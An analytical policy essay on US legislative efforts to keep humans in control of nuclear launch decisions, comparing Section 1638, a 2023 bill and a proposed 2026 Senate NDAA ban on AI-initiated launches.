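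In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose replacing the emphasis on a human step with a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, such as less than one in 10 million per year. They borrowed the approach from nuclear power plant regulation. Analysts would start from a possible error, such as an AI reporting missiles that do not exist, and estimate the probability that each safeguard in turn fails to stop it. They would multiply these figures to get the risk from that error, then add the risks from all such errors to get the total.

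As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI reports a false attack once in ten years, backup systems miss one error in 1,000, officers miss one in 100 of those that remain, and the president acts on one in ten of the false warnings that reach him. The risk of an accidental launch would then be one in 10 million per year. If officers came to trust the AI and missed half the errors instead, the risk would be 50 times higher, even with the same number of humans in the loop.

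The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows the real numbers. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organizational factors poorly, and in this example the result depends heavily on how often officers catch mistakes. They also accept that quantifying the risk with confidence may be impossible, but think the attempt would still show that promises of human control are inadequate. That doesn't quite follow, because a human check may greatly reduce the risk even if analysts cannot measure by how much.

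Saltini and Pan worry that such promises create an "illusion of safety". Most of the other critics still want the promise kept. Lin called existing commitments to human control useful, though he preferred "meaningful human control" because it directs attention to what the person is supposed to do. Klare and Liang see keeping a human in the loop as a "starting point" and want every nuclear power to adopt it. Guerra considers a law on human oversight "essential but insufficient" and would add research on AI safety and confidence-building measures with China.

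A skeptic could object that even this minimum addresses something nobody intends to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, and that the greater danger is AI making people more likely to start a nuclear war. Lin also knew of no serious proposal to let a computer make the decision.

Yet McGiffin and Lowther's plan came fairly close, and Guerra thinks growing doubt that US forces would survive a first strike could make an American "dead hand", a system for automatic retaliation, a real possibility. Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks but also "relatively easy to proscribe". If the military has no plans for such a system, a ban would barely constrain it now but could matter a great deal if a later government decided to build one. This is a good argument for a prohibition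 but a weaker one for Section 1638, which does not make an automated launcher illegal.

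## The 2026 attempt to turn the policy into a prohibition

In 2026, the Senate returned to the question of automating nuclear launches because some members, mostly Democrats, were uneasy about how the Pentagon was changing its AI policy in general. There is no sign that the Pentagon planned to automate launches at the time.

### Why the question returned

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints on AI. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.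 On June 5, President Trump signed the memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09.

The dispute with Anthropic was not about nuclear weapons, and the directive does not mention them. The administration also repeated the human-in-the-loop promise in May, weeks before the memorandum. It therefore seems unlikely that Trump ordered the rewrite in order to automate launches.

Even so, these events made legislation more important. If vendors cannot restrict how the Pentagon uses their models, and the department can rewrite its own rules, the only firm limits left are laws. The only law Congress had passed on AI and nuclear launches was Section 1638, which forbids nothing, so a government lawyer could have argued that an automated launcher was a "lawful use".

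The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 does not seem to have added any limit on AI in launch decisions, though it did restrict the Pentagon's use of certain AI products. The Senate Armed Services Committee's NDAA for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would extend that restriction to Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies.

### How the ban got into the committee's bill

Several Democratic senators introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026, including Elissa Slotkin (S. 4113), Adam Schiff, and Mark Kelly, who worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on June 2, would have banned the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

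It largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. Reed was the senior Democrat on the committee, and Coons was the senior Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee. The Republican majority accepted their text into the draft NDAA, which the committee finished two days later.

Coons and Reed's bill would have made it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" under human oversight, and the ban on AI launch decisions took up two lines of it. This may have made the proposal easier for Republicans to accept.

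The committee loosened some parts of the text. Coons and Reed wanted "continuous and rigorous" human oversight, and the committee changed this to "appropriate" oversight. It also removed their requirement that the Pentagon get a warrant before using AI to monitor people in the United States. Other changes made the text stricter. The committee deleted an exemption for some weapons that no operator continuously monitors, and a waiver that would have let an official delay updated legal reviews during a conflict. The waiver never applied to the nuclear ban. The committee also extended that ban, which had covered only launching a nuclear weapon, to detonating one.

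The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. All nine opponents were Democrats, including Gillibrand, Kelly and Slotkin, who had written AI bills of their own, and Elizabeth Warren, who had cosponsored Markey's bill in 2023. The vote is little evidence of their views on the nuclear ban, because they were voting on a $1.15 trillion defense bill.

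### What the ban would cover

The ban is in Section 1647 of S. 4784, which would add section 4577 to Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces. Under subsection (e)(1), the defense secretary could not use "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban has no waiver. It begins "Except as may be provided in another statute", but only Congress could create such an exception.

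The committee defined autonomy to include any capability that makes a system's action automatic. The ban would therefore cover a simple trigger as well as an advanced AI, whereas Section 1638 covers only AI. The ban carries no penalty and doesn't cut off funding. But the secretary would have to report to Congress every year until 2037 on how the department was administering the new section, and keep a central record of failures and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The 2023 bill had no reporting requirement.

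In another respect, the 2026 ban is narrower than the 2023 bill. It applies only to the defense secretary, while the 2023 bill covered all federal spending. A president who asked a chatbot whether to launch and followed its recommendation would probably not violate the ban.

The most important word in the ban is "decision". Nuclear warheads contain fuzes that set them off automatically, and the committee's bill would also let the Air Force buy up to 125 arming and fuzing assemblies. By "decision", then, the committee must have meant the choice to use a weapon, not every automatic step that follows.

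That reading creates a problem with plans like McGiffin and Lowther's, in which the president would choose responses before a crisis and software would help carry them out. A government lawyer could argue that the president had already made the decision and the machine was only executing it, as a fuze does. The opposing argument seems stronger the more the machine must judge whether an attack has happened, because launching then depends on a judgment that no person has made. The 2023 bill dealt with this more directly by requiring human control over when a weapon is used.

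Another doubt comes from a clause that limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapon systems and AI used in lethal targeting. The committee defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select its own targets, so a simple automatic launcher with a fixed list of targets might fall into neither category. If the clause also applies to the nuclear ban, the ban would not cover such a launcher, leaving much the same loophole as in the 2023 bill.

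The clause probably doesn't limit the ban. The drafters put the ban under the heading "Prohibitions" and used "requirements" elsewhere for the rules on oversight and review. The same list also bans surveillance of people in the United States, which has little to do with lethal targeting. Applying the clause to that list would make the surveillance ban almost meaningless. Congress could easily settle the matter by stating that the prohibitions apply to every system.

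The committee also wrote that nothing in the section should be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis or war, which is when a nuclear launch would almost certainly happen. Lawyers normally use a clause like this to interpret ambiguous wording, so it probably would not override an explicit ban, but officials who wanted an automated launcher in wartime could cite it.

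The committee described the whole section as "intended to be temporary in nature" until the technologies mature and need less oversight. The section set no expiry date, so the ban would remain until Congress repealed it. The committee's reasoning fits nuclear weapons poorly, because the sponsors of the 2023 bill saw human judgment as a legal and moral requirement that would apply however good the software became.

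### The House bill and the state of the act

The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach in H.R. 8800, its version of the NDAA. The bill would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate bill, but would leave more of the details to the department. The Arms Control Association's account of the House text mentions no nuclear ban. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the House bill is titled, includes a pilot program on technologies for authenticating "human authorization for consequential actions". Such technologies could help prove that a person approved an action, but a pilot program would not require a person to approve a nuclear launch.

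The House committee approved its bill 44 to 12, again with only Democrats opposed. The opponents included Seth Moulton, a cosponsor of the 2023 bill, and Sara Jacobs, whom Encode had credited for her part in Section 1638. The full House passed the NDAA 216 to 212 in July, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text the House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version. The act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the nuclear ban was still a proposal.

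A late finish would not be unusual, since the 2024 compromise also came out in December. This time only the Senate committee's bill, not the House's, seems to have a provision on AI and nuclear launches. The negotiators could keep the ban, drop it, or turn it into another statement of policy. If Congress does not finish the act before its term ends in January 2027, both bills will lapse.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published a fact sheet on each committee's bill, and neither mentions AI. The Senate fact sheet lists many nuclear provisions, including a ban on reducing the land-based missile force, two new theater-range weapons, and a briefing on reducing nuclear risks with Russia and China. It omits the ban on AI launch decisions, even though the Center had followed the much weaker Section 1638 from committee to final act in 2024.

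Readers who relied on the Center's fact sheets would not have learned that a Senate committee had approved the kind of prohibition the Center's sister organization endorsed in 2023. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the Center was indifferent. Its fact sheets cover only selected provisions, and the ban is easy to miss because the committee put it about 50 sections after the main nuclear provisions, under a heading about acquiring autonomous weapons and AI.

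### One warning under the three texts

Suppose US satellites report a large missile attack. The table shows how the 2023 bill, Section 1638 and the 2026 Senate text would treat four uses of software in responding to it.

| Use of software | 2023 bill (never passed) | Section 1638 (law) | 2026 Senate text (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system launches missiles without any person | Forbidden, with a possible loophole for fixed targets | Contrary to US policy if the system uses AI, but not forbidden | Forbidden, with a possible loophole for decisions made in advance |
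| AI picks the targets and a person approves the launch | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed, but probably subject to review |
| AI assesses the warning and the president acts on it | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| AI drafts strike options for the president | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, perhaps subject to review |

The texts differ most on fully automatic launch. Section 1638 does not make a fully automatic launch system illegal, but either of the other texts would forbid using one in most forms. It might be harder to avoid the 2026 ban by calling a launcher semi-autonomous, because the ban doesn't depend on that classification unless the scope clause applies.

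The 2023 bill is the least clear on whether AI could pick the targets if an officer approved the launch. It would have required human control of target selection, but only for autonomous weapons systems, and a system that waits for an officer's approval may not be one. Even if it were, a quick approval might not amount to control. Section 1638 requires only a human action in carrying out the president's decision, and the officer's approval would meet that requirement.

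The 2026 ban doesn't cover targeting either, but other parts of the Senate text would regulate it. Before the Pentagon fields an AI targeting system, senior officials would have to verify that people could exercise appropriate judgment over it, and the department would have to test it under realistic conditions. Section 1653 would also require the Pentagon to run exercises that assess automation bias and check whether commanders can question or override a weapon system's outputs. Gillibrand's bill would have banned the use of AI for targeting.

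A mistake might matter most at the warning stage, but all three texts do little about that stage. The 2023 bill and Section 1638 allow AI to assess an attack. The committee probably didn't intend the 2026 ban to cover these assessments either, since that would outlaw much of the early-warning work that Congress praised in Section 1638. Someone could still argue that the ban applies when an AI's assessment leads the president to launch, because the AI is then in use "for the decision".

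The committee's testing rules would probably not help with false alarms, because warning software is neither a lethal autonomous weapon nor a targeting tool. Coons and Reed's version lacked the clause limiting the rules to those systems, so it might have covered warning software, although it too exempted systems "that are not weapon systems".

The president would not gain time to check the warning either. Both committees' bills would bar the Pentagon from lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles or deploying fewer than 400 of them. The vulnerable silo missiles, which Lin saw as a reason to launch on warning, would therefore stay on alert.

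Strike options fall between targeting and advice. The 2023 bill would probably have let officers use AI to draft them, and in Section 1638 Congress encouraged the use of AI in planning. The 2026 text would probably allow this too, but it might require a review, because its rules cover AI that supports a human official's decision to engage a target. It is unclear whether a list of options for the president counts as such support. None of these texts would require the president to see an option that the AI had left out.

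### What the United States and China have put in writing

On September 15, 2026, Lieu and Markey also wrote to Trump, asking him to seek a commitment from Chinese President Xi Jinping. Xi and Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A renewed commitment would at least have shown that this understanding had survived a change of American president.

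Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions. It is also weaker in one way, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, so the 2024 statement is more useful for nuclear weapons.
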